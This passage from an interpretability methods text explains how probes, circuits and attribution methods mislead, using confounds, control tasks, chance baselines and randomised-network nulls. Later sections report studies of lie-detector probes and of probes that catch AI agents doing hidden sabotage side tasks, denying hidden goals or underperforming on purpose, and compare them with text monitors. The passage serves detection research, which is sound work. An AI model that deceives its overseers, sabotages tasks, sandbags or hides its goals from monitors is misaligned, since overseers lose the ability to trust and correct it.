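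Steering shows that w affects the verdict, but the interpretation of w still comes from the labelled examples. Deleting the component along w, or patching it from one review to another, has the same weakness.

The solution is to build the vector from a new contrast in which favourable and unfavourable texts appear equally often with each star rating. Then ρ = 0, the stars cancel, and w = 2a·u. A second vector, built from stars printed under otherwise blank reviews, is also useful for measuring how much the stars alone move the verdict. Balancing the reviews does not address the other ways interventions mislead.

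### Campbell and Fiske's matrix

The dependency check relies on the researcher's knowledge of how the methods work. Campbell and Fiske's proposal was to look for dependence in the results as well. Every psychological test, they argued, is a "trait-method unit", whose scores reflect both the trait it is meant to measure and the way it measures it. To tell the two apart, one must measure at least two traits by at least two methods and correlate everything with everything. They then list four requirements:

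- Measurements of one trait by different methods should correlate significantly, and strongly enough to be worth pursuing.
- They should correlate more strongly than measurements that share neither trait nor method.
- They should also correlate more strongly than measurements of different traits by the same method.
- The pattern of correlations among the traits should look the same whichever methods produced it.

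Meeting the first requirement is convergent validity, and the other three concern discriminant validity.

Here is an invented matrix for the film reviews. The traits are sentiment and sarcasm, and each has its own probe and its own SAE feature. The two probes and two features each score every review, and the table gives the correlations between the scores.

| | Probe, sentiment | Probe, sarcasm | SAE, sentiment |
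|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, sarcasm | 0.50 | | |
| SAE, sentiment | 0.70 | 0.25 | |
| SAE, sarcasm | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.20 |

Sentiment passes. Its probe and its SAE feature correlate at 0.70, more than either does with anything else in the table. Sarcasm fails, although a paper that reported only its own two measurements could describe 0.30 as modest agreement. That figure even beats the 0.25 and 0.15 between measurements with nothing in common. But the sarcasm probe correlates at 0.50 with the sentiment probe. It has more in common with another probe than with another measurement of sarcasm, which suggests that it owes much of its score to the method. Both probes might be responding to the length of the review, for example. (With only two traits there is no pattern to compare, so the fourth requirement does not apply.)

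Noise complicates this reading because it limits how strongly two measurements can be expected to correlate. The maximum expected correlation is the square root of the product of their reliabilities, where a measurement's reliability is its correlation with a repetition of itself. If the sarcasm probe had a reliability of 0.6 and the feature 0.5, the maximum would be √0.30, or about 0.55. A correlation of 0.30 is then a little over half that maximum, which is stronger agreement than it first appeared, but the correlation of 0.50 between the probes still needs explaining.

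Campbell and Fiske found failures like this throughout their own field. In one study, interviews gave a correlation of 0.64 between people's attitudes to their fathers and to their bosses. This was weak evidence for a general attitude to authority, because attitudes to peers, who have no authority, correlated with both at least as strongly in the same interviews. Attitude to the boss measured with a checklist of traits did not correlate positively with attitude to the boss in the interviews. In another study, hunger and thirst in laboratory animals, both measured with an activity wheel, correlated at 0.87. Repeated measurements of each correlated about as well (0.83 and 0.92), so the wheel could hardly distinguish hunger from thirst. Hunger measured with an obstruction box, a very different apparatus, correlated with hunger measured on the wheel at only 0.48.

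The matrix detects faults that affect a method whatever it is measuring, but it can miss faults that affect only one of the things measured, which matters a great deal for interpretability. The stars could cause such a fault because they correlate with sentiment and not with sarcasm. They could produce the whole 0.70 without changing any other number, and sentiment would still pass.

One way around this is to treat the confound as a trait with its own probe and feature. Stars and sentiment coincide in the original reviews, so the new measurements would match the old ones almost perfectly, and the matrix would correctly fail to distinguish sentiment from stars in those data. With reviews whose stars sometimes contradict the text, the matrix can show whether each method tracks stars or sentiment.

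### A proposed threshold for circuits

Mechanistic Validity, the framework behind the IOI case study, turns these ideas into rules for circuits. Its introductory page lists no author, and the framework's proposed thresholds are not accepted standards.

In Mechanistic Validity's *Evidence Families*, the framework sorts evidence into six families according to the kind of signal. Causal evidence comes from interventions. Structural evidence comes from examining a network's learned weights without running it, and representational evidence from its activations, as with a probe. The remaining families cover the model's behaviour, the amount of information its parts carry, and the reliability of other measurements. A circuit passes if two methods from different families pick out mostly the same components. Mechanistic Validity's *Construct Validity* measures this with the Jaccard index, which divides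 the number of components both methods selected by the number that either selected:

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The proposed minimum is 0.5. For two sets of equal size, that means having two thirds of their members in common.

Activation patching and a classifier applied to the weights count as a valid pair. So do a linear probe and edge attribution patching (EAP), which uses gradients to estimate the effects of patching. Zero ablation and mean ablation do not, since they tend to fail together. The argument for pairing methods from different families is sound, within limits. A backup component can hide the main one from any ablation, but not from an analysis of the weights, which never runs the network. A weight analysis may instead find structure that the network never uses, but an intervention would show that the structure is unused.

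These are all faults in the methods, but using methods from different families does not protect against faults in the data. EAP and a linear probe count as a valid pair even when both run on the same reviews with the same stars. The weight classifier is not automatically safe either, because it has to learn from heads already labelled as members of a circuit. If those labels came from patching, some agreement with patching is built in. Mechanistic Validity acknowledges a version of this problem and asks researchers to state whether the reference circuit came from the same family of methods.

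The framework's measurements are unsettled. For IOI, it estimates an overlap of about 0.67 between patching and the weight classifier, but the case study gives about 0.61 for patching and weight analysis and adds that nobody has reported a systematic comparison. For subject-verb agreement (choosing between "is" and "are"), the overlap between a weight-based circuit and an EAP circuit was about 0. Mechanistic Validity's *How to Run a Convergence Check* cites an overlap near 0 between those two methods to call both circuits, IOI included, "underdetermined". The cut-offs also vary. "Strong" agreement begins at 0.6 in one place and 0.7 in another, and Mechanistic Validity's *Criterion C5 — Convergent Validity* offers the 0.5 rule for circuits of up to 20 components, fewer than IOI has.

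The framework also applies Campbell and Fiske inconsistently. Its written criterion requires different methods to agree more about one circuit than a single method's results agree across different circuits. Its formula only requires them to agree more than measurements that share neither circuit nor method, which is a much easier test. In the invented matrix, sarcasm would meet the formula's requirement but not the written one.

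The harder test needs figures for one method across several tasks, and the case study has none for IOI. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) provides some for other models. It used EAP-IG, a variant of EAP, to find component-level circuits in the Gemma-2 models. The circuits for any two tasks overlapped by 0.62 to 1.00, and those for IOI and Boolean logic were identical. A threshold of 0.5 would therefore count every pair as the same circuit found twice. The tasks may share most of their mechanisms, but their neuron-level circuits never overlapped by more than 0.12, so how much they appear to share depends heavily on how finely the method divides the network.

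### What chance would produce

Two random sets also overlap. If each method picks k components at random from N, the expected overlap is roughly

J ≈ k / (2N − k)

GPT-2 Small has 144 attention heads, so the overlap expected by chance between two sets of 26 is about 26/262, or 0.10. An overlap of 0.67 is far above that. If each method named 96 heads, the overlap expected by chance would be 0.5, and the proposed threshold could not distinguish real agreement from chance.

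The formula assumes that every head is equally likely to be chosen, which is rarely true. Many methods favour late layers, where a change passes through little of the network before reaching the output. If two methods each drew 26 heads at random from the last four of the model's twelve layers, their expected overlap would be 26/70, or 0.37, without either having found anything. To test whether a few top-ranked components carry most of an effect, *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) compares them with random sets of the same size, matched for layer and kind of component. This is a better baseline, and the same matching would suit a comparison between two methods.

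Agreement above chance is weak evidence that two methods have found the same circuit. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) compared every pair of circuits produced by 7,561 combinations of defensible analysis choices. The mean overlap was 0.14, about 45 times what chance would give for a circuit of the median size (200 connections), so any reasonable significance test would reject chance. Yet the typical pair shared only 4% of its connections, too few to call the circuits the same.

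Two analyses can also agree because of how the software breaks ties. If many attention heads have equal scores and the software always takes the first ones in its list, the analyses can agree almost perfectly on heads that scored no higher than others left out. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026), top-ten lists of heads overlapped by 0.666 on one split of the data and 0.554 on another when the selection was deterministic, but by only 0.028 and 0.027 when the researchers broke ties at random.

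No single value of J can therefore serve as the threshold for enough agreement. It makes more sense to require that two methods agree about a task more than matched random sets would, and more than either method's circuits for different tasks agree with each other. The comparison should also account for unequal sizes. If one method identifies ten heads and another identifies those ten plus 16 more, J is only 0.38.

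### Agreement that comes from the mathematics

Some methods agree because they are the same calculation in different notation, and a paper that presents them as independent counts the same evidence twice. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey by Sarpong and Commey (2026), collects several examples from input attribution. One popular family of methods uses Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the inputs by averaging what each input adds to every combination of the others. KernelSHAP estimates these values by a weighted regression, so its agreement with an exact calculation is evidence about the quality of the estimate and adds no evidence about the network. Similarly, DeepLIFT approaches Integrated Gradients, another attribution method, when the steps between inputs are small.

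A less obvious case arises with rules that send a score backwards from the output, layer by layer, and keep only positive contributions. Each layer then multiplies the scores by a matrix with no negative entries. Take two outputs, "favourable" and "unfavourable", start with a score of 1 on the one to be explained and 0 on the other, and let every layer apply

M = ⅓ × [2 1; 1 2]

where the semicolon separates the rows. After one layer the scores are (0.667, 0.333) for "favourable" and (0.333, 0.667) for "unfavourable". After five they are (0.502, 0.498) and (0.498, 0.502). The two explanations have become practically identical, although they are supposed to account for opposite verdicts. The reason is that a product of many positive matrices tends, under fairly mild conditions, towards one that turns every starting vector into a multiple of the same vector.

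Sixt, Granz and Landgraf showed in *When Explanations Lie* (2020) that many of the backward rules then in use for image classifiers, though not DeepLIFT, produced maps that hardly depended on the network's later layers and looked much the same whichever class they were meant to explain. Two such rules may well highlight the same parts of an input for reasons that have little to do with the network's decision.

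A simple discriminant test reveals the problem by using each rule to explain the opposite verdict for the same review. If the highlighted words stay the same, the rules' earlier agreement did not depend on the verdict.

### When methods disagree

Disagreement is hard to interpret, partly because sound methods often disagree. If each method detects a true claim 80% of the time, as in the film-review case, two independent methods testing a true claim will disagree 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2). Before treating a negative result as evidence against a circuit, one should check that the method could have found it. *What Would Falsify It?* includes such a check. A ranking of components counts only if the effect measured on a separate subset of the data is large enough relative to its spread and to the matched random sets. Without that check, a flat ranking could mean either that the mechanism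 is spread over many components or that the measurement was too coarse to detect it.

Input attribution has the longest record of disagreement. Krishna and colleagues, who named this the disagreement problem, compared six attribution methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction, as reported by Sarpong and Commey. Gan, Zikry and Allen (2025), in *Are machine learning interpretations reliable?*, tested 14 ways of ranking the importance of features in tabular data, repeating each analysis on 100 random splits. Different methods gave different rankings even where the models predicted about equally well. Agreement was highest among tree-based and linear methods. Permutation importance, which shuffles one feature and measures how much the predictions worsen, agreed best with the model it was applied to. So even the agreement they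 found was partly due to methods working in similar ways or using the same model.

A common reply is that methods disagree because they answer different questions, and for some pairs this is demonstrably right. To compute Shapley values, one must decide what it means for a feature to be absent. One option is to replace the feature with a reference value and leave the others unchanged. Another is to average over the cases that match the features still present. Sarpong and Commey explain that these two options agree in general only if the features are independent of one another.

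Suppose the film-review network outputs 1 for five stars and −1 for one star and does not use the text, while text and stars always match. The reference values are averages over all reviews, so the starting output is 0. For a five-star review, the replacement version gives the stars a credit of 1 and the text 0, because changing the text alone never changes the output. The averaging version gives each 0.5, because either is enough to predict the output. Both results are correct, since the first describes what the network depends on and the second describes what its output correlates with. The difference between them is a useful sign that the data contain a confound.

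However, if every conflict between methods is explained by saying that they answer different questions, disagreement can never count against a claim, even though agreement can support it. A researcher who gives this reply should be able to state each question and explain why the answers should differ in this case. *Criterion C5* takes a similar approach to an overlap near zero, which may mean that one method is flawed, that the methods are tracking different real properties, or that the circuit's name covers more than one thing. The framework calls for reporting the disagreement as a main result and investigating it.

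Causal tracing, a form of activation patching, is one way to locate a fact in a language model. The researcher corrupts the input so that the model gets the fact wrong, then restores activations one place at a time to see which bring the right answer back. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the layer found this way is also the best one to edit to change the fact. It found that the tracing results were almost no help in choosing which layer to edit. The choice of layer predicted an edit's success far better than the tracing results did.

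Causal tracing tests where restoring the right information is enough to restore an answer, while editing tests where new weights can produce a different one. Since each layer adds to the output of earlier layers, a model might retrieve a fact at layer 6 and still allow an edit at layer 15 to outweigh it. Causal tracing may therefore be right about where the information passes, but it loses editing as a supporting method. If edits work equally well at layers where tracing found nothing, a successful edit at layer 6 is no evidence that the model keeps the fact there.

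Circuits with different connections can also perform the same function. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) extracted circuits from different groups of inputs and found that the Jaccard index of their connections was as low as 0.37, yet they produced equivalent outputs on all the groups. Within a model, overlap was almost uncorrelated with how well a circuit found on one group worked on another. A low Jaccard index is thus weak evidence that two methods have found different mechanisms. The paper instead recommends a transfer test, which runs each circuit on the inputs used to find the other. If each works better on its own inputs, the difference between them probably affects what the network does.

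## How can a probe succeed by reading the wrong thing, and which controls show it?

Probes are the cheapest supporting method to run, and it is easy to get a good score from one for the wrong reason. A linear probe has one weight for each number in the activation h. It outputs

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + k))

and training adjusts the weights w and the constant k until p is near 1 for favourable reviews and near 0 for unfavourable ones. Accuracy on the training reviews means very little, so only held-out reviews count. When Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, trained probes for 148 visual concepts such as "horse" and "car" on an image-recognition network, they used 50 images with each concept and 50 without. Every probe classified its own training images perfectly, but average accuracy on new images was 81%.

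High held-out accuracy shows that a probe has learned something that generalises to similar data. It doesn't show what the probe has learned, because the held-out reviews come from the same website as the training reviews and also have stars at the foot of the page.

The earlier formula for a layer that stores both the reviewer's judgement and the stars, h = a·s·u + b·t·v + noise, shows how badly this can go. Suppose the layer stores the stars twice as strongly as the judgement (a = 0.5, b = 1), with noise of standard deviation 0.5 in every direction. In the original reviews the stars always match the text, and the best linear probe then points along a·u + b·v. Training gives the stars more weight simply because they are the stronger signal. A probe trained on reviews whose stars vary independently of the text points along u alone. Their expected accuracies are:

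| Test reviews | Probe trained on the original reviews | Probe trained with independent stars |
|---|---|---|
| Original, held out | 98.7% | 84.1% |
| Stars deleted | 67.3% | 84.1% |
| Stars reversed | 9.0% | 84.1% |

A researcher who picked the probe with the higher held-out accuracy would pick the one that reads the stars. The other probe recovers the reviewer's judgement from the same activations 84% of the time, so it would also be a mistake to read the 9% accuracy in the bottom row as evidence that the layer has lost that information.

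Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues deliberately trained probes on other probes' false positives. For example, they collected 50 images without a horse that an ordinary horse probe had classified as horses. They then trained a new probe to separate those images from other horseless images, so none of its training images contained a horse. Averaged over the 148 concepts, such probes still recognised the concept with 74% accuracy, against 81% for ordinary probes and 50% for guessing. The two kinds of probe also pointed in similar directions, with a mean cosine similarity of 0.62 (1 means identical and 0 unrelated). Ordinary probes for "sink" and "toilet", which tend to appear in the same rooms, had a similarity of only 0.44.

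Some of that similarity is built in, because the second probe was trained on the first one's mistakes. An image mistaken for a horse may show a cow, and a horse probe should arguably respond to a cow's legs and coat. The ordinary probes also carried some information about their concepts. A small step along the "dog" direction raised the network's scores for dog breeds about 70% of the time, against roughly 50% for most other classes. But accuracy alone hardly distinguished these probes from ones trained without any examples of the concept.

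### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, were worried about a different failure, in which the probe itself learns the task. They studied probes that predict parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. Their control task gives each distinct word a random tag and keeps that tag wherever the word occurs. "Ran" might count as an adjective in every sentence. Since grammar is no help, a probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. They define

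selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The larger probe could have got nearly the same part-of-speech score by memorising words, which its accuracy on that task alone doesn't reveal. Shrinking its hidden layer to ten units barely changed its accuracy (97.2%) but raised its selectivity to 16.6. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4), perhaps because the first layer makes it easier to identify the word.

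That explanation points to a weakness in the measure, because success on the control task depends on how clearly the activations identify each word as well as on the probe's capacity. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) ran into this problem with a prompt-based probe that scored 74.48% on the control task, only 19.80 points below its score on the real task. By this measure, it was the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests indicated the reverse. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks don't resemble language, since "love" can be a noun or a verb in English but has only one tag in a control task. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring how compactly one can describe the labels given the activations. This accounts for both the probe's accuracy and the effort needed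 to reach it, and the paper reports that it removes the need to tune the probe's settings.

A control task must attach its random labels to something that recurs across inputs. If each review had its own random label, a probe could learn nothing from them that applied to new reviews, so every probe would score about 50% on the control and look selective. A better version for film reviews would give each film a random label, which tests whether the probe could have memorised which films critics like. *Refit the Probe* (2026) used a different control for networks that track a running quantity, such as whether a sequence has contained an odd or even number of ones. It shuffled whole sequences of labels between inputs, and control accuracy stayed at the level expected from position in the sequence alone. That rules out position as the source of the probes' near-perfect scores, but it does not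 test whether the probes memorised words.

None of these controls detects a confound in the real labels. Barez and colleagues take high selectivity to mean that the activations encode the target property, but this inference fails for the star reader because the stars help it predict the real labels but not random ones. If both probes in the table above scored 50% on a control task, the star reader's selectivity on the original reviews would be 48.7 points and the better probe's 34.1. A confound that is easy for a probe to detect therefore makes the probe look more selective.

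### Controls for confounded labels

The most direct remedy is to cross the concept with the suspected confound, here by using the same balanced mix of texts and star ratings that removed the stars from the steering vector. A crossed test set shows what an existing probe responds to, and in a crossed training set the stars don't help a new probe predict the concept. Researchers should report accuracy separately for each combination, because a probe that reads only the stars would still score 90% overall if only one test review in ten had contradictory stars.

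Crossing controls only for confounds that somebody has identified. If favourable reviews also tend to be longer, a probe that measures length will still pass. Crossing may even add a confound, because a very favourable review with one star can look like sarcasm or a misprint, and the network may process it unusually.

Matched pairs offer some protection against confounds that nobody has thought of. The researcher takes one review and reverses its judgement with as small an edit as possible, so that both versions have the same film, author, length and stars. A probe that depends only on these shared features gives both versions the same score and fails the test. But if every edit swaps "superb" for "dreadful", a probe that detects only those two words still passes.

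Another option is to hold out whole topics or formats, such as by training on reviews of dramas and testing on reviews of horror films. An ordinary random split puts every topic in both the training and test sets, so a cue found only in dramas helps in the test too. Holding out topics exposes that cue, but not one that is present everywhere, such as a row of stars on every page. If the probe fails, it may have relied on a spurious cue, or the network may represent the judgement differently in the new format. A probe for whether a model recognises that it is being tested should also be evaluated on test formats it was not trained on.

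A surface-text baseline measures how well one could do without the activations. It might be a classifier that counts words and punctuation, or another language model that reads the text. (An untrained copy of the network is a related baseline.) If the baseline matches the probe, the probe's accuracy is no evidence that the network has computed anything beyond what is obvious from the text. A match doesn't show that the probe uses surface cues, since the activations could carry both those cues and deeper information. A baseline that does badly may just be too weak. For example, a word counter will miss star symbols if the researcher removed symbols before counting.

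Finally, researchers can score the reviews along directions with no relevant content, such as random vectors or probes for an irrelevant label. If many of these do nearly as well as the sentiment probe, a good score is easy to get. Random vectors are a weak control, though. In a 4,096-dimensional space, a random vector's cosine similarity with any given direction is typically about 1/√4096, or 0.016, so a star detector will beat nearly all of them.

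Crossing is the best of these controls for a known confound, because it makes the confound and the concept predict different results on the same reviews. The other controls are mainly useful for finding confounds not yet identified.

### Truth or the expected answer?

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) describes a case in which two explanations of a probe fit the training data equally well. In the paper's game, the prompt gives a language model a secret bit, 0 or 1, which the model should report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. The model answers in a letter code that changes on every trial, which separates the answer from the symbol it prints. After training with rewards, Google's Gemma-2-9B answered falsely on every rival trial in the evaluation.

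A truth probe trained only on ally trials and tested on rival trials had an AUROC of 0.006 at the last layer, averaged over three training runs. (AUROC is the probability that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so 1 is perfect, 0.5 is guessing and 0 is perfectly backwards.) On ally trials the truth and the answer the game prescribes are the same, so a probe trained on them could be detecting either. On rival trials they are opposites, so the probe's AUROCs for the truth and for the prescribed answer must add up to 1 whatever the network does, and the same probe detects the prescribed answer with an AUROC of 0.994. The low score therefore doesn't show that the model had learned to hide the truth or had stopped representing it. A probe trained on both kinds of trial recovered the truth from the same activations with an AUROC of 1.000.

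This is the same problem as in the film-review table, with the prescribed answer in place of the stars. Jayabahu acknowledges that the comparison has limits. The second probe had about twice as many training examples, so separating the labels may not explain all of the improvement. The prompt also states the bit, so the probe may find a copy of the input instead of anything the model worked out. In another version, the model had to infer the bit by comparing the lengths of two queues. The probe was then at chance up to layer 16 and reached 1.000 in later layers, whereas it could find a stated bit by layer 4. This is evidence against simple copying, but no model reliably deceived rivals in this version. Training on ally trials also does not always produce a backwards probe. In two models that gave rivals the same answer regardless of the bit, such probes scored 0.815 and 0.969.

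In a second experiment, Jayabahu gave one Llama model 14 different instructions about deceiving rivals and retrained the probe for each. The retrained probes scored from 0.080 to 1.000 on rival trials. A single probe that was trained under one further instruction and then left unchanged scored from 0.875 to 1.000. For one instruction, the retrained probe scored 0.080 and the unchanged probe 0.986 on identical activations. Both were 100% accurate on held-out ally trials, so held-out accuracy did not reveal the difference. A paper that retrains its probe for every condition may therefore report a change in the probe as a change in the model.

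### Lie detectors and role-play

The same problem affects probes proposed as lie detectors. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) collected 8,916 answers from three language models, some given as an ordinary assistant and others while playing one of 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They counted a false answer as a lie if it contradicted what the model says as an ordinary assistant.

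On Llama 3.3 70B, most of the earlier detectors separated true from false answers with AUROCs between 0.86 and 0.94. But in that test every false answer followed a prompt that set up a character, and every true answer followed the ordinary prompt, so a probe could succeed by detecting the prompt. When the researchers placed both kinds of answer after the character prompt, the AUROC of a detector trained on instructions to be honest or dishonest fell from 0.862 to 0.438. A detector that probes the model's reply to "Did you lie?" fell from 0.901 to 0.328. A detector trained on true and false answers to identical prompts changed little, from 0.906 to 0.901, as one would hope, since the prompt did not distinguish its training examples.

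That matched detector failed badly on another test. The researchers asked sums such as 7 + 6 and told the model to put its answer in square brackets. They paired a true answer that broke the instruction, "(13)", with a false one that followed it, "[11]". The detector's AUROC was 0.032, so it almost always ranked the two the wrong way round. In its training pairs, the true answers had presumably also been the ones that followed instructions. All but one of the other earlier detectors also scored below 0.4, and the exception tended to give backwards results on other tests.

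Von Klinski and colleagues then trained a probe partly on examples in which the prompt demands a wrong answer. It scored 1.000 on the bracket test and on similar tests for two other confounds. They admit this is unsurprising, since they designed the training data to separate those confounds from truth. Its score of 0.976 on the character answers is better evidence. Results on Gemma 4 show the limits of crossing. The "Did you lie?" detector was nearly perfect on all three confound tests but scored 0.171 when both answers followed the character prompt, presumably because it was misled by something that none of the tests varied.

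Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, tested two deception probes from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, also on Llama 3.3 70B, with falsehoods not meant to fool anyone. The probes wrongly flagged 87 to 100% of responses that were sarcastic, part of a "wrong answers only" game, or recitations of an actor's line. When the model translated or paraphrased a lie, the rate stayed below 36%. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the probes detect role-play, falsehood or talk about deception rather than an intention to deceive.

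The evidence supports the negative half of that conclusion better than the positive half. A translated lie has much the same content as a recited one, so content alone cannot explain the probes' responses. But a false-alarm rate also depends on a threshold, and an unusual style could push every score over it. One of the probes was also trained on unfinished statements, while the test averaged its scores over whole responses.

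The two papers also define a correct result differently. Gupta and colleagues count a falsehood told in character as honest, while von Klinski and colleagues count it as a lie. For example, the Goldowsky-Dill probe trained on role-play flagged 96% of the answers given as a medieval peasant, which is a failure in the first paper. In the second, an AUROC of 0.941 for separating characters' falsehoods from the assistant's true answers counts as a fairly good result. More careful crossing cannot settle which label role-played answers should have, so researchers have to decide that before they choose any controls.

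### Probes that detect sabotage

The most encouraging results come from *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026), which defines its target as a statement the model believes to be false, regardless of intention. The researchers trained probes on 163,016 transcripts from 28 kinds of source, then tested them on AI agents, some of which had been told to pursue a hidden side task alongside their ordinary work. After each step, they inserted a question about whether the agent had done anything the user hadn't asked for, and used the probes to score the answer "No". The best probe reached an AUROC of 98.7% on the SHADE-Arena tasks and 98.0% on the BashArena tasks, compared with 97.7% and 97.6% for the best monitors that read only the agent's visible actions. The gap was wider at a false-alarm rate of 1%, where one probe on the largest Qwen model in the study caught 25 to 28 percentage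 points more of the sabotage steps than a text monitor did.

This work used several of the controls described above. The training set has equal numbers of true and false examples, and the researchers controlled for transcript length and the number of messages. Many examples add a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" to an earlier exchange and combine an honest or dishonest first answer with an honest or dishonest reply. All four combinations appear, so neither an earlier lie nor the word "Yes" necessarily reveals the label. At test time, the probe's score is usually the difference between its scores for "Yes" and "No" in the same context, which cancels much of the context's effect. Where models had produced their own lies, the researchers added text the models had not produced, so that a probe could not rely on whether the model had produced the text. The probe was trained on mostly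 artificial conversations and then tested on long agent transcripts, which is a demanding test on held-out formats.

In the agent experiments, part of the probes' advantage over the text monitors may come from traces of the secret instruction, because the agent had read its system prompt and the text monitors had not. Hollinsworth and colleagues limited this problem by counting the steps before the side task began as negative examples. A probe that responded only to the instruction would raise false alarms on all of those steps.

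A cleaner test used two models that both denied having the same hidden goal, but one was lying. With the visible reasoning removed, the transcripts looked the same, yet a probe separated them with an AUROC of 99.5%. A confound in the text cannot explain that result, but a difference in training might. Developers had fine-tuned only the lying model to pursue the goal, so its activations could differ whenever the subject comes up.

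Another model was trained to promote a fictional cloud company to business customers and deny doing so, but to behave normally with free users. Probes caught its denials to business customers almost perfectly (99.7%) but did much worse with free users (75%), although the weights were the same. Fine-tuning alone is therefore not enough to set off the probe. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that with free users the model takes on a persona that "believes" it has no hidden goal. That may be right, but it makes a missed detection hard to count against the probe without separate evidence about what the model believes. They looked for such evidence in a different model, trained to do badly at mathematics. The probes scored only 63% on its denials, but 93% once the conversation contained an example of the hidden behaviour.

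They also compared the probes with the model's own answer probabilities when it was asked about its honesty. Across eight models with hidden goals, this self-report did about as well as their most flexible probe, with a median of 91.3% against the probe's 90.8%. So for hidden goals, the probe often added little beyond asking the model. These experiments all test detection, which is enough for a monitor, but showing that the model uses what the probe detects requires another kind of experiment.

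### Does the model use what the probe finds?

Ravichander and colleagues (*Probing the Probing Paradigm*, 2020) found that models encode linguistic properties even when their task does not require them. Amnesic probing, the deletion test introduced earlier, checks whether a model uses such a property. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (*Amnesic Probing*, 2020) applied it to BERT. They repeatedly trained a linear probe and deleted the directions it used, until no probe did noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. They then measured how well BERT could still predict words. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions.

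| Property | Probe accuracy | Always guessing the commonest label | Directions deleted | Word prediction afterwards | After deleting random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3% | 31.8% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5% | 13.2% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 11.4% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |

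Before any deletion, BERT predicted about 94% of the words correctly. The clearest evidence that BERT uses a property is for coarse parts of speech, since deleting information about them hurt its predictions far more than deleting random directions. For grammatical relations, random deletion did nearly as much damage, as expected, since the procedure removed 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions. A probe can easily decode where a phrase starts, but deleting that information did no harm. Across six properties, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and importance to BERT was only 0.09.

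Deleting the phrase information was harmless when BERT could see the words it was predicting. When the researchers hid those words, the deletion lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%, while the random control lowered it to 57.5%. BERT may therefore make a little use of phrase boundaries when it has to guess a missing word.

Deletion can remove too much or too little. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, report that the repeated-probe procedure also makes random changes to the activations, and that mean projection and LEACE, two newer methods, remove information more precisely. *Refit the Probe* warns against the opposite mistake of treating the deletion of a single direction as a test of whether the model needs the information, because another copy may survive. Training a fresh probe after the deletion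 shows whether one has.

A removal test, like steering, inherits any confound in the probe it starts from. As a further check, Elazar and colleagues give the model the correct labels for the deleted property and retrain the later layers. If performance recovers, the deletion probably removed little else. On the original reviews, this check would pass for the wrong reason, because the correct sentiment labels are also correct labels for the stars. The researcher would have to take the direction from reviews whose star ratings are independent of sentiment, delete it, and see whether the verdicts get worse on reviews without stars.

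## Would the method find the same thing in an untrained network?

The 2009 analysis of the dead salmon tested each of the thousands of voxels (small volumes) in a brain scan without correcting for the number of tests. With, say, 8,000 voxels and a 0.1% chance of a false alarm in each, an average of eight would appear active in a brain where nothing is happening. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the acceptable error rate by the number of tests. To keep the chance of any false alarm below 5%, each voxel would need a p-value below 0.05/8,000, or about 0.000006.

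Scanning a dead salmon was a more useful idea than correcting for multiple comparisons, which was already standard statistics. Everyone knew the fish was not reacting to the photographs, so any positive result had to come from the method. Researchers can do the same with a neural network by running the whole analysis on a copy that cannot contain the learned mechanism, usually one with random weights. Such a copy is a computational null, and it takes little compute to make because it needs no training.

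### From randomised copies to a p-value

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns the comparison into a statistical test:

1. Choose a null and state which part of the claim is false in it.
2. Choose one number that measures the result, such as a probe's held-out accuracy, and compute it for the trained network.
3. Draw the null B times, with new random weights each time, and repeat the whole analysis on each draw, including training the probe and choosing its settings.
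4. Compute

p = (1 + number of draws at least as extreme as the observed value) / (B + 1)

The formula adds 1 because it counts the trained network as one more draw. If training made no difference, the trained network's score would be equally likely to take any of the B + 1 places in the ranking, so it would come first with probability 1/(B + 1). This is the smallest possible p, which is 1/21 (0.048) with B = 20 and 1/101 (0.0099) with B = 100. The test is valid with few draws, but it can't produce a very small p unless B is large.

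Suppose a sentiment probe scores 0.85 on the film-review network, where guessing would score 0.50. On 20 randomised copies of the network, the same procedure scores 0.70 on average and 0.74 at most. No copy reaches 0.85, so p = 1/21, or about 0.048. If one copy had scored 0.86, p would have been 2/21, or about 0.095. The probe beats guessing by 35 percentage points, but it beats guessing by an average of 20 points even on untrained copies, so only the other 15 are evidence that the network learned something.

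Testing every layer separately brings back the multiple-comparisons problem from the salmon study. With 12 layers, the Bonferroni correction requires p to be at most 0.05/12 at each layer, which takes at least 239 randomised copies of the network. The researcher can use fewer copies by running a single test on the accuracy at the best layer, provided that each randomised copy is also scored at its own best layer.

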